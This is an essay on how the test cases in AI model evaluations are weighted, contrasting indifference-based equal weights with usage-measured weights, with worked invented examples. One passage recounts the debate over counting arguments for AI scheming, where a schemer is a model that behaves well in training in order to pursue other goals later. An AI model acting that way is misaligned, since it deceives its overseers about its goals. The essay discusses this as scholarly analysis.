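# Equal weights for test cases: whether symmetry justifies them or the weights must be estimated from data

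## What the weights in an evaluation decide

To evaluate an AI model, someone gives it a set of inputs, judges each response and combines the judgments into a score. The inputs may be exam questions, coding problems, customer conversations or, in red teaming, attempts to make the model behave badly. The score is usually a plain average, which gives every input the same weight. For example, if a model misbehaves on 30 of 1,000 prompts, its failure rate is 3 percent.

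Evaluators often don't state the assumption behind that step. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) write that evaluations generally weight prompts equally, and that doing so treats the prompts as a representative sample from some distribution of interest. They add that for language models this distribution usually has no clear definition, because it depends on what each user does with the model. Probability theory, survey statistics and the practice of testing offer different answers about what, if anything, justifies counting each case once, and these answers differ even on what a weight is.

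### The parts of a score

A test case is one input that the tester gives to the model, usually a prompt or a whole conversation. The tester draws cases from a pool of candidates, which survey statisticians call the frame. The test distribution, Q, is the distribution from which the tester draws cases. The usage distribution, P, is how often each kind of input occurs in real use, which software engineers call the operational profile. P and Q can differ. If a tester writes 50 prompts about nerve agents and 50 about cooking, each topic makes up half of Q, regardless of how often users ask about it.

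Write *f* for the result on a case: 1 if the model fails, 0 if it does not. Give each case a weight *w*, which is how much the case counts in the final score, and let the weights add up to 1. The score is then

S = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

and the plain average is the special case in which every weight is 1/n. The same formula works for categories of cases. There *f* is the failure rate within a category and *w* is the combined weight of the cases in it.

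Take an assistant that receives four kinds of request, and two candidate models to run it. The numbers are invented.

| | Share of real use | Model 1 failure rate | Model 2 failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Medical | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.9% | 5% | 2% |
| Weapons | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
| Score with equal category weights | | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| Score with usage weights | | 0.29% | 0.58% |

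Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts from each category and the models fail at exactly these rates. Model 1 fails 261 times in 4,000 and model 2 fails 135 times, so model 2 looks about twice as safe. Weighting each category by its share of real use instead makes model 1 look about twice as safe, even though the responses are the same. Weapons requests account for 5 of the 6.5 percentage points in model 1's failure rate under equal weights, but only 0.02 of the 0.29 points under usage weights. Model 2's failures on everyday requests add almost nothing to its failure rate under equal weights, but account for 0.45 of the 0.58 points under usage weights.

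### Drawing a case and counting it

A tester makes two decisions about every case in the pool, and people often confuse them. The sampling probability is the chance that the case enters the test, and the weight is how much its result counts if it does. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, a paper on studies that check their results as the data arrive, Hait (2026) keeps the two strictly separate, so that the target distribution defines what the study estimates and the sampling policy determines only where the observations come from. Hait allows the target to come from deployment logs, a population that a policy defines, or a mixture that the researcher simply chooses.

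A short correction connects the two. To estimate the failure rate in real use from cases drawn under Q, multiply each result by the ratio P/Q for its category and then take the average. With 1,000 prompts per category, Q is 0.25 throughout, so each everyday result gets a multiplier of 3.6 and each weapons result a multiplier of 0.004. The expected value comes out right because Q cancels:

Σ Q × (P/Q) × f = Σ P × f

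For model 1 that gives 0.29 percent again.

The tester could also have drawn the 4,000 prompts in proportion to use and counted each of them once. That test would also estimate the 0.29. "Equal weights" is therefore ambiguous, because weighting prompts equally also weights categories by usage when the prompts were drawn in proportion to use. But the proportional draw would contain 3,600 everyday prompts and only four about weapons. Model 1 fails on one weapons request in five, so it would pass all four about 41 percent of the time. Drawing 1,000 weapons prompts and giving each a very small weight avoids this problem and still gives the right overall rate.

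Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, show how much the two ways of counting can differ. They used synthetic bank transactions designed for testing money-laundering detection. One test set holds 1,015,669 transactions, of which 0.12 percent are illicit. To save on model calls, they kept all 1,251 illicit transactions, sampled twice as many legitimate ones, and weighted each selected transaction by the inverse of its selection probability. If each selected transaction counts once, a useless detector that flags everything is correct in 33.3 percent of its alarms. With the weights, the figure is 0.123 percent, the same as in the full set.

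Weighting also changed the ranking of the language models tested. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest unweighted F1 score (a combined measure of how many alarms are correct and how many illicit transactions the detector catches), while the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B had the highest weighted one. This swap matters little, because every model's weighted precision was close to that of a detector that flags everything.

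The correction requires a probability sample, which Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) define in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* as one where every unit in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. They argue that evaluations should start from such a sample. If a pool contains no weapons prompts, weighting cannot add them. If conversations were graded because of complaints or because a reviewer noticed them, their chances of selection are unknown, so the correction cannot divide by them.

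### Three targets for one average

A tester who reports a 3 percent failure rate may mean the rate on the questions tested, across a wider population of similar questions, or in real use. The arithmetic can be the same for all three, so they are easy to confuse.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 technical report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the first two targets separate names. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. Accuracy is the share of successes, so it equals one minus the failure rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) had already used an idea similar to generalized accuracy, treating the questions as a random draw from a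 hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population".

The difference shows up in the error bars. Miller splits the uncertainty of an average score into two parts. One comes from the luck of which questions ended up in the test. The other comes from the model's own inconsistency, since it may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. In symbols,

variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

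For benchmark accuracy, the first part drops out because the questions are fixed. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes the two parts 1/12 and 1/6. With 100 questions, each asked once, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for generalized accuracy and 4.1 for benchmark accuracy. Asking each question repeatedly shrinks the error in benchmark accuracy toward zero, but the error in generalized accuracy never falls below 2.9 points, because more answers to the same questions give no information about questions outside the benchmark.

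Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluation can therefore show that one model beats another on the benchmark's own questions without showing that it would do so on similar questions.

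Neither of these is the rate in real use. The wider population in generalized accuracy consists of questions similar to those in the benchmark, so it has the same mix of topics. If a quarter of a test's prompts are about weapons, the result generalizes to a hypothetical population of requests in which a quarter are about weapons. Adding more prompts from the same source makes the estimate for that population more precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the rate for the requests users actually send.

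For the plain average to equal the rate in real use, the way cases got into the test must also have no connection with whether the model fails on them. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for this. When a sample is drawn from a population of records, the sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between being in the sample and the value of the record, divided by the share of records in the sample. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and it is zero when there is no linear relation between them. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it needs no probabilistic assumption.

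Testers of AI models often break the condition on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety results on a set of conversations built around cases that the company's existing models were not yet handling well. Because the set deliberately favors cases where models fail, its failure rate will be higher than the rate in use. OpenAI warns, in a sentence repeated from an earlier system card, that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The results are still useful for comparing one model with the next on hard cases, which is how the company uses them.

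Even a weak correlation between which responses are sampled and how satisfied users were with them can bias an average. Kawano and colleagues used a dataset of conversations in which users had graded every response for satisfaction, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then computed unweighted averages as if the samples were random. When they sampled 5 percent of the responses, the correlation between selection and satisfaction had a magnitude of only 0.029. The bias persisted as the samples grew, while the 95 percent intervals narrowed around the wrong value. These intervals contained the true average much less often than 95 percent of the time.

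### When the weights change the answer

Meng's formula carries over from selection to weighting. Suppose there are *k* categories with weights that add up to 1, so that the average weight is 1/k. The covariance of weight and failure rate across the categories is the average of their products minus the product of their averages:

Cov(w, f) = (1/k) Σ w f − (1/k) × (average f)

Multiply both sides by *k*:

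weighted score − equal-weight score = k × Cov(w, f)

In the example, the covariance of usage share and failure rate is −1.56 percentage points for model 1. Four times that is −6.24, which is how much the model's score changes when usage weights replace equal weights. For model 2, the covariance is −0.70 and the score changes by −2.80. Both covariances are negative because the assistant's users mostly ask for things that both models handle well. Model 1's is larger in magnitude because its failures are concentrated in the rare categories.

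Weights therefore affect the score only when failure rates are linearly correlated with them, however much the rates vary. If a model failed on 2 percent of cases in every category, its score would be 2 percent under any weights. To compare two models, we apply the formula to the gap between their failure rates in each category. Model 1's failure rate minus model 2's is −0.4 points on everyday requests, 0 on medical ones, 3 on cybersecurity and 10 on weapons. The weights can change the ranking because model 1 does better on everyday requests and worse on cybersecurity and weapons. If model 2 had been at least as good in every category, no choice of weights could have put model 1 ahead.

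Ailem and colleagues tested how weights affect scores and rankings on four real benchmarks, using models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. They drew 100,000 sets of random weights for the prompts in each benchmark and recomputed the scores. On three of the benchmarks, a model's score could move by up to 10 percent. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On a news summarization benchmark, there were effectively no swaps.

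Weights drawn uniformly at random favor no kind of prompt on average, so swapping places half the time on ANLI mostly indicates that the two models were nearly tied. This procedure is mathematically the same as the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard way to gauge sampling noise. In a more relevant experiment from the same paper, the researchers grouped prompts by which models failed on them and reweighted the prompts according to their place within the groups. Some models moved by as many as five ranks. Weights that follow a pattern can be correlated with failures, and usage shares follow a pattern, since some requests are common and others are very rare.

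The algebra shows how a given set of weights affects a score, but not where the weights should come from. On one view, a tester with no evidence favoring one case over another should weight them equally, a rule philosophers call the principle of indifference. Frequentists reply that a weight represents how often an input occurs in the world, so the tester has to measure it and cannot infer it from a lack of evidence. On a third view, equal weights are a decision about what the test is for, and the tester has to defend them on those grounds.

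## The case for equal weights from ignorance and symmetry

The principle of indifference dates from the early days of probability theory, when mathematicians worked out the odds in games of chance by counting cases. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English translation of a book that grew out of a 1795 lecture, defines a probability as the number of favorable cases divided by the number of possible ones. This definition only works if the cases are equally possible. Laplace defines equally possible cases in terms of what we know, as those we are "equally undecided about in regard to their existence".

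In one of Laplace's examples, one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone is about to draw from urn C. A person who doesn't know which urn is which should give black a probability of 1/3. If they learn that urn A holds white balls, they should raise the probability to 1/2, and if they then learn the same about urn B, they should raise it to 1. The contents of urn C never change. A probability in this sense describes what a person knows, so it can be reasonable without matching any frequency.

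### From insufficient reason to maximum entropy

The German physiologist and philosopher Johannes von Kries later named the rule the principle of insufficient reason. Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Under this principle, if we know of no reason to favor one of several alternatives, then relative to that knowledge they are equally probable.

Keynes also restricted the rule to cases where the relevant evidence is symmetrical, so that anything bearing on one alternative has a counterpart bearing on the other. A tester who knows a lot about how often people ask for recipes but nothing about how often they ask about toxins does not meet this condition. Keynes also excluded alternatives that we can split into more alternatives of the same kind, to block paradoxes in which dividing the same possibilities differently gives different probabilities.

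The physicist E. T. Jaynes restated indifference as a consistency requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Suppose a tester knows only that the next request will fall into exactly one of four categories. Swapping the labels of two categories leaves the tester with the same problem and the same information, so those two categories must have equal probabilities. This holds for every pair, so each category must have a probability of 1/4. Jaynes extended this reasoning to continuous quantities and applied it to Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about random chords of a circle.

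Jaynes's other generalization, maximum entropy, also covers cases where the tester knows something. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p log p

The rule is to choose, from all the distributions that fit what we know, the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume information we don't have. If we know only that the probabilities add up to 1, we maximize H with a multiplier λ for that constraint and get

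−log pᵢ − 1 + λ = 0

for every case *i*. Nothing in this equation except pᵢ depends on the case, so all the probabilities are equal and each is 1/n.

More information can make the maximum-entropy probabilities unequal. Jaynes considered a die that averages 4.5 over many throws, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The probabilities then rise from about 5 percent for a one to about 35 percent for a six. The method therefore assigns equal probabilities when we know nothing that separates the cases.

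### The argument applied to prompts

None of these writers had AI evaluations in mind, but their reasoning carries over to a set of prompts:

1. Nothing the tester knows makes one test case more likely to arise than another.
2. If the evidence supports several possibilities equally, they must get equal probabilities.
3. A score should weight each case by its probability.

Each case should therefore count equally. Users will almost never send the exact text of a test prompt, so "arise" has to mean that a user sends a request of the kind the prompt represents.

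A tester can have grounds for equal weights even when usage is known to be very lopsided, as long as the tester doesn't know which categories are the common ones. The invented assistant's usage shares ran from 90 percent for everyday requests down to 0.1 percent for weapons. Suppose the tester knew the four shares but had no idea which belonged to which category. There are 24 ways to match them, and if all are equally probable, the expected share of every category is 25 percent. Model 1's failure rate in use would be anywhere from 0.29 to 18.4 percent, depending on the match, and its average over the 24 matches is 6.5 percent, which is exactly the equal-weight score.

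A tester can most plausibly claim to have no relevant knowledge before a product's release, when there are no logs, and when comparing prompts that differ only slightly. If two prompts ask the same question about two obscure toxins, the tester probably has no idea which toxin more people will ask about.

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that possibilities equally supported by the evidence should get equal probabilities. If the evidence favors neither of two possibilities, he argues, a person who is more confident in one of them has no reason to be. One could object that this person should have a range of confidence rather than an exact degree. A tester who accepted this objection and knew nothing about the usage shares would report that model 1's failure rate in use lies somewhere between 0.1 and 20 percent, its lowest and highest category rates.

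In White's argument against ranges, you start with no idea whether some statement is true. A friend who does know covers both faces of a fair coin and writes the statement on one and its denial on the other, with the true one on heads. You watch the coin land with the statement facing up. You now know that the statement is true if and only if the coin landed heads, so you must be equally confident in both. Seeing that face seems to give you no evidence about whether the statement is true or whether the coin landed heads. You should therefore still give heads a probability of 1/2, which means giving the statement 1/2 too, and White concludes that 1/2 was the right figure from the start. Defenders of ranges can answer that your confidence in heads should also become a range, because you have just linked the coin's result to a statement you know nothing about.

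Philosophers still disagree about the principle of indifference. Meacham, in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, argues that White's defense fails, and Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, reports that philosophers widely reject the principle as a rule of ideal rationality because of its paradoxes. The underlying disagreement is about whether a body of evidence can permit more than one reasonable degree of confidence. The axioms of probability cannot settle this, since any nonnegative weights that add up to 1 satisfy them. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, points out that the principle has no rigorous formulation in ordinary probability theory, and builds a system of inductive logic in which it has one.

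The case for weighting by probability is simpler. Weighting each kind of request by its chance of arriving gives the chance that the model fails on the next request. Anyone who wants to know how often to expect failures needs that number. A tester may want the score for another purpose, such as guarding against the worst case, but an argument for equal weights on those grounds isn't based on probability.

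Defenders of indifference can also challenge their critics to name a less arbitrary set of weights. For *n* cases, 1/n each is the only set that stays the same however we relabel the cases. Any other set favors some cases, and the tester has to say why, for example, prompts about nerve agents count twice and prompts about explosives once. This is a good reply to a critic who agrees that there must be a single score and has no evidence about usage. It is much weaker against a critic who has usage logs or would rather publish the four category rates separately.

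### Ignorance, known symmetry and exchangeability

The argument appeals partly because equal probabilities plainly work for dice and coins. But we know a good deal about dice. If a die is well made and someone throws it properly, we can predict that 6,000 throws will produce about 1,000 sixes, give or take 60. Someone who knew only that a device has six possible outcomes would have no basis for that forecast.

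Strevens wrote about inferring probabilities from symmetries in 1998, and a later paper, *Probability Out Of Determinism*, explains where such forecasts come from. It describes someone spinning a wheel with equal red and black sections. The starting speed determines the color on which the wheel stops. As the speed increases, the result alternates between red and black in narrow bands, and within any small range of speeds about half lead to red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy. Because of it, the exact habits of the person spinning hardly matter. If the speeds vary smoothly over several bands, about half of the spins will end on red.

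If we repaint the wheel so that a third of the sections are red, the share of spins that land on red falls to about a third. A person who applied indifference to the two possible colors would still say one half. The physics must also be combined with facts about how people spin, because a machine that used exactly the same speed every time would produce the same color every time. Strevens concludes that the dynamics alone are not enough and adds facts about actual frequencies.

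It can be hard to tell which physical symmetries matter. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Tychomancy*, a later book by Strevens, takes an example from Jaynes: moving a coin's center of gravity along its axis makes the coin lopsided but doesn't change how often it lands heads when flipped. North's *An Empirical Approach to Symmetry and Probability* (2010) argues that inferences from symmetry succeed for empirical reasons, not because of an a priori principle of indifference. Indifference doesn't explain the equal probabilities in textbook problems either. Two coins have four equally probable results because we are told beforehand that the tosses are fair and independent, as the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* notes.

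A coin of unknown bias shows how little we can infer about frequencies from ignorance alone. Let θ be the coin's long-run share of heads, and suppose we consider every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally probable. The probability of heads on a single toss is then 1/2, the same as for a fair coin, but the probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for a fair coin.

| | Coin known to be fair | Coin of unknown bias |
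|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the first toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of heads on both of the first two tosses | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Probability that 1,000 tosses give 45 to 55 percent heads | 99.9% | 10% |
| Probability of heads on the next toss, after 8 heads in 10 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Laplace already knew about the difference in the second row. If a coin favors one side and we don't know which, the first toss still has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the second toss is more likely than not to match the first. The third row matters most for evaluation. Someone who says 1/2 about the fair coin is also forecasting that about half of all tosses will be heads, but saying 1/2 about the biased coin implies no such forecast, and frequentists object to calling that number a probability at all.

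The last row depends on exchangeability, a concept that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti put at the center of the theory of learning from data. Tosses are exchangeable for a person who thinks their order makes no difference, so that eight heads followed by two tails is as probable as any other sequence of eight heads and two tails. De Finetti's theorem, which Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, sets out for an infinite series of tosses, says that such a person must reason as if the coin had a fixed but unknown θ. A particular sequence with *h* heads and *t* tails then has the probability

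∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ)

where μ describes the person's opinion about θ before the first toss. The theorem places no restriction on μ. A person may think that the coin almost certainly favors heads and still regard the tosses as exchangeable. Schwarz doubts that reasonable opinions always have this symmetry, and for user requests the order may well matter, since people's needs change over time.

If a tester does accept that the order of requests makes no difference, exchangeability lets the tester learn from them, and what the tester learns may be that the categories are very unequal. Suppose the tester starts out thinking that every possible set of shares for the four categories is equally probable. The estimated share of each category is then

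(requests seen in the category + 1) / (all requests seen + 4)

which is 25 percent before any data come in. After ten requests, nine everyday and one medical, the estimates are 71 percent for everyday requests, 14 for medical ones and 7 for each of the others. After 1,000 requests in the proportions of the example, they are 89.7, 8.1, 2.0 and 0.2 percent. Only the figure for weapons, based on a single request, still shows much influence from the equal start.

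Exchangeability could justify a plain average in another way. If a tester judges that the tested prompts and users' future requests are exchangeable, the failure rate on the prompts, with each prompt counted equally, is a natural estimate of the failure rate on those requests. But this assumes that the prompts have the same mix as the requests, which is not credible for a test in which a quarter of the prompts are about weapons.

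User requests also lack a physical mechanism, like that of a roulette wheel, that would make them equally likely. Vasudevan observes in *Symmetry and Probability* that symmetry directly fixes probabilities only in highly contrived settings. People built dice and roulette wheels to make their outcomes equally likely, but no one has arranged for the public to ask about cooking and nerve agents equally often. Evaluators do have one symmetrical device, a random number generator that picks prompts from the pool. It gives every prompt the same chance of being sampled, but that chance is unrelated to how often users send requests of that kind.

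### What evaluators already know

Most evaluators who average their results don't appeal to indifference. Ailem and colleagues treat equal weighting as an assumption that needs examining, and Miller's error bars depend on a claim about sampling. The argument from ignorance would support what evaluators do by default, but we shouldn't assume they accept it.

They would also have trouble with its starting point. Anyone who builds a test for a general assistant knows, before seeing any logs, that more people want help with an email than with a nerve agent. Very little data would confirm this. If all four categories were equally common, the chance of nine or more everyday requests among the first ten would be about 1 in 34,000. Keynes's condition of symmetrical evidence rules out indifference here, and so does Laplace's rule that if cases are not equally possible, we must first determine how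 possible each one is.

Laplace did the same. He used birth registers to estimate the probability that a newborn is a boy, rather than assigning 1/2 to each sex because there are two alternatives. Registers from districts across France listed 110,312 boys and 105,287 girls over three years, a ratio of about 22 to 21, and Laplace took similar figures from elsewhere as a sign that boys really are more likely. In the problems Laplace calls the most important in the field, we don't know the possibilities of the simple events and have to look for them in past events.

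A defender of indifference can accept all this and apply the principle only to what the tester doesn't know. The table shows the results for the two invented models as the tester learns more. In the second row, the tester knows only how the categories rank by frequency and averages over every set of shares that fits that ranking. In the third row, the tester knows the everyday share and splits the rest equally, which is also the maximum-entropy choice.

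| What the tester knows | Everyday | Medical | Cybersecurity | Weapons | Model 1 score | Model 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
| The order of the shares | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| The everyday share | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.96% | 0.88% |
| All four shares | 90% | 8% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.29% | 0.58% |

Knowing the order alone cuts model 1's score by almost two thirds. Adding the size of the everyday share nearly erases model 2's lead, and adding the remaining shares reverses it. The second row is open to dispute, because maximum entropy is also a reasonable way to express the same partial ignorance, and it gives different weights. If the tester knows only that each category is at least as common as the next, equal shares are still possible, and maximum entropy selects them because they have the highest entropy. The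 difference between the methods matters little in practice, because testers usually know that some categories are much more common than others, as well as which ones.

Indifference is still reasonable within a group of prompts when the tester can't tell which are more common. If weapons requests have a combined weight of 0.1 percent and the test contains 1,000 similar questions about them, dividing that weight equally is hard to improve on without more evidence. But testers often know that some prompts within a category are more common than others. Red teamers mix one-line questions with long role-playing scenarios that they have polished over many attempts, and far more users will send the one-line question. A tester who relies on indifference has to put these in separate groups and find the weight of each group some other way.

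## The frequentist case that weights must be measured

Frequentists can find those weights only by counting. They define the probability of an event as the share of cases in which it happens over a long series, so a category's weight is its share of the requests users send.

### Probability as a long-run frequency

The Cambridge mathematician Robert Leslie Ellis defended this view in an 1842 paper. He could not separate the judgment that one event is more likely than another from the belief that it will happen more often in the long run. In 1850 he added that ignorance is no ground for inferring anything, an objection that later frequentists kept repeating.

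Venn turned the idea into a general account in *The Logic of Chance* (first published in 1866). He wanted probability to deal with "laws of things and not of the laws of our own minds". Probability, on his account, starts from a series of individual cases, such as births or throws of a die, in which some feature turns up in a steady proportion. Venn held that only experience can establish that proportion, and he rejected the principle of sufficient reason, a relative of the principle of indifference, as a substitute. Charles Sanders Peirce added in *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903) that "happening by chance" has no meaning until the speaker specifies the series.

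The mathematician Richard von Mises made the definition exact in 1919. Suppose *m* of the first *n* cases in a series have feature A. The probability of A is the value that this share approaches as the series goes on forever:

P(A) = lim m/n, as n → ∞

Von Mises also required the series to be random, meaning that no rule for selecting part of it in advance changes the limit. If medical questions make up 8 percent of all requests but 12 percent of those sent on weekends, selecting only weekend requests changes the limit, so the full stream of requests fails the requirement. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who also defined probability as a limiting frequency, proposed estimating it by assuming that the share observed so far will hold and correcting it as more cases come in.

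Real series end, so the limit describes what would happen if they didn't. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, rejects the idea that such probabilities exist in the world. An evaluator doesn't have to settle that dispute, because the frequentist case about weights needs only the shares of each kind of request in a finite series. A model in service for a year receives a finite number of requests, and anyone with the full logs could afterward work out what share of them were about medicine.

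### Equal shares as a factual claim

For a frequentist, a uniform distribution over categories is a claim about how often users ask about each one. If it is true, users will ask about cooking as often as they ask about nerve agents, and anyone with a log of their requests can check this.

The claim would be bold even for a tester with no idea what users ask. If the tester considers every set of shares equally probable, each of the four categories has an expected share of 25 percent, but the chance that all four shares lie between 20 and 30 percent is 0.4 percent.

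Frequentists can accept the 25 percent weights as a report of what the tester knows. They object when a developer multiplies these weights by failure rates, gets 6.5 percent for model 1 in the earlier example, and treats the result as how often the model will misbehave. That rate would mean about 65,000 failures in a million requests, whereas with the example's real usage shares there would be about 2,850.

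The best-known use of the objection in AI safety concerns scheming. Some researchers worry that training will produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. One argument for this is that far more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than would not. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the number of possible goals is no guide to probability unless training picks among them evenly. In their parody of the argument, trained networks should almost always fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit it and generalize. Yet in an experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems did generalize. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming was their main target, answered that giving up indifference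 leaves open what to believe before data arrive. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems right to spread our suspicion widely, although nobody designed the town to work like a die. This is a gap in the frequentist case, because frequentists have no probability to offer before data arrive. But Carlsmith also accepts that good evidence about how training works could quickly outweigh the count of possible goals, and comparable evidence about user requests is much easier to get.

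### The operational profile

Software engineers faced the question of weights decades before AI evaluators did. Any sizable program accepts far more inputs than anyone can test, so a tester has to choose some, and the choice affects how many failures turn up. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories built a testing method around the operational profile, the engineers' name for the usage distribution. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe the method, which works as follows:

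1. List the operations that users ask the program to perform, and decide what counts as a failure.
2. Measure how often users ask for each operation. This means talking to customers and sometimes studying systems already in use.
3. Draw test cases in the same proportions.
4. Record how long the program runs between failures, fix the faults, and continue until the estimated failure rate meets a target with the desired confidence.

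Suppose 70 percent of a cash machine's operations are withdrawals, 25 percent balance checks, 4 percent deposits and 1 percent PIN changes. A test of 1,000 runs in the same proportions would contain 700 withdrawals and 10 PIN changes. Frequentists accept counting each of these runs once, because the tester has drawn them in proportion to use.

In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, a system failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time while its developers fixed the faults. The estimated failure rate fell from 13 an hour to 0.85, against a target of 0.05. They calculated from the pattern of failures, with 95 percent confidence, that the system would reach the target within another 10.2 hours. Such a figure is useful to customers only because of step 3. If testers draw cases strictly according to the profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field.

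Testers may also depart from the profile to save time. They can leave out repeated cases that are unlikely to reveal anything new, which makes failures appear faster than they would in use. In the example the failure rate doubles, so the expected rate in the field is half the measured one. Halving the measured rate is a crude version of the P/Q correction, and it also works because the testers know how far their test departs from real use.

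*Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives an example of testing without a profile. A program processes radar signals, and a tester who doesn't know which signals to expect generates inputs uniformly at random. Real radar signals have a great deal of structure that the overwhelming majority of possible inputs lack, so the test is unlikely to include even one input that the program could receive in use. Payroll files pose the same problem, since the entries in a real file follow regular patterns and depend on one another. In both cases the tester can get much closer to real use with existing data, such as live radar signals or old payroll files.

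Prompts are like radar signals in this respect. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Even if people might plausibly write a trillion trillion of them, a uniform draw would pick one of those with probability 10⁻⁷⁶. Evaluators instead write or collect plausible prompts first and then weight those equally. This removes the gibberish, but the mix of topics still depends on who assembled the pool.

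Hamlet, however, was also skeptical of the operational profile. Hamlet argued that every input to a large program may be a special case, so we can't infer anything about behavior on rare inputs from good behavior on common ones. Hamlet also doubted that any distribution describes the use of such programs, and noted that software often passes tests that closely imitate real conditions and then fails badly on live data. The special-case argument is a weaker objection to measuring an overall failure rate than it seems, because a random sample of requests gives an unbiased estimate of that rate even if no two requests have anything in common. It is a stronger objection to drawing conclusions about rare inputs from a test that barely includes them. Neither of Hamlet's points supports uniform weights, which Hamlet says cannot lead to accurate predictions of failures in use.

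### Usage-weighted scores for AI models

Some AI researchers now want evaluators to measure usage too. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) proposes that evaluators publish a deployment-weighted score beside the simple average. They would weight each of a benchmark's subjects by its share of use, estimated from usage logs or similar data. Because these shares depend on the setting, Gans suggests separate scores for a few standard ones, such as consumer chat, office work and coding assistance. Evaluators would also report how unevenly the model performs across subjects, and would publish safety and truthfulness results separately instead of including them in the average.

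The extra scores take little work to compute once the usage shares are available. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects. An evaluator who has a model's score in each subject can compute a figure for office work and another for consumer chat without running the model again. Prompts that users submit are another source of weights. Gans points to Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors write prompts and vote on the responses, as closer to real use than a fixed list of questions. But its visitors may not want the same things as, say, a company's employees, so its prompts need reweighting as well.

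Gans also argues that simple averages flatter a model, and compares its knowledge to a bridge on pylons. Half of the spans are 2 meters long and half are 8, so the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80 percent of the distance on long spans, and the average span underfoot is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

A benchmark that gives every region of tasks the same weight would underweight the large gaps in a model's knowledge, where the model makes the most errors.

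This conclusion also assumes a uniform distribution. A person crossing the bridge covers every meter once, and in Gans's model users' tasks fall evenly across the space of possible tasks. If users instead spent 90 percent of their time on the short spans, the average would be 2.6 meters, and the benchmark would be too harsh. The invented assistant is such a case, because its users mostly ask for things that both models do well. An evaluator therefore can't use Gans's model to predict whether usage weights will raise or lower a particular model's score. That is a good reason to collect the usage data, even without the bridge example.

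### Which requests to count

Once everyone has agreed to count, the hardest problem for frequentists is choosing which class of cases to count. Suppose an engineer in Canada uses a security company's AI product to ask how a computer worm spreads. The request belongs to the class of all requests that reach the underlying model, and also to the narrower classes of requests from Canada, requests sent through that product and requests sent this year. Cybersecurity questions may make up a different share of each class. To find the probability of a single event, we must first put it in a class, and different classes give different probabilities. Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in a 1949 passage that Höltgen quotes.

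The choice can change which model looks safer. The table applies the two invented models' failure rates to four classes of requests. The shares are also invented, and the failure rate within each category is held constant.

| Requests counted | Everyday | Medical | Cybersecurity | Weapons | Model 1 failure rate | Model 2 failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, this year | 90% | 8% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.29% | 0.58% |
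| Users in one country | 85% | 13% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.60% |
| Users of one security product | 60% | 0% | 39.8% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| All users, next year | 78% | 10% | 11.8% | 0.2% | 0.81% | 0.75% |

If we leave weapons aside, model 1 does better whenever everyday requests are more than 7.5 times as common as cybersecurity requests. That is true of the first two classes but not the others. All four rows can be correct at once, and more data would make each one more precise without showing which one to use.

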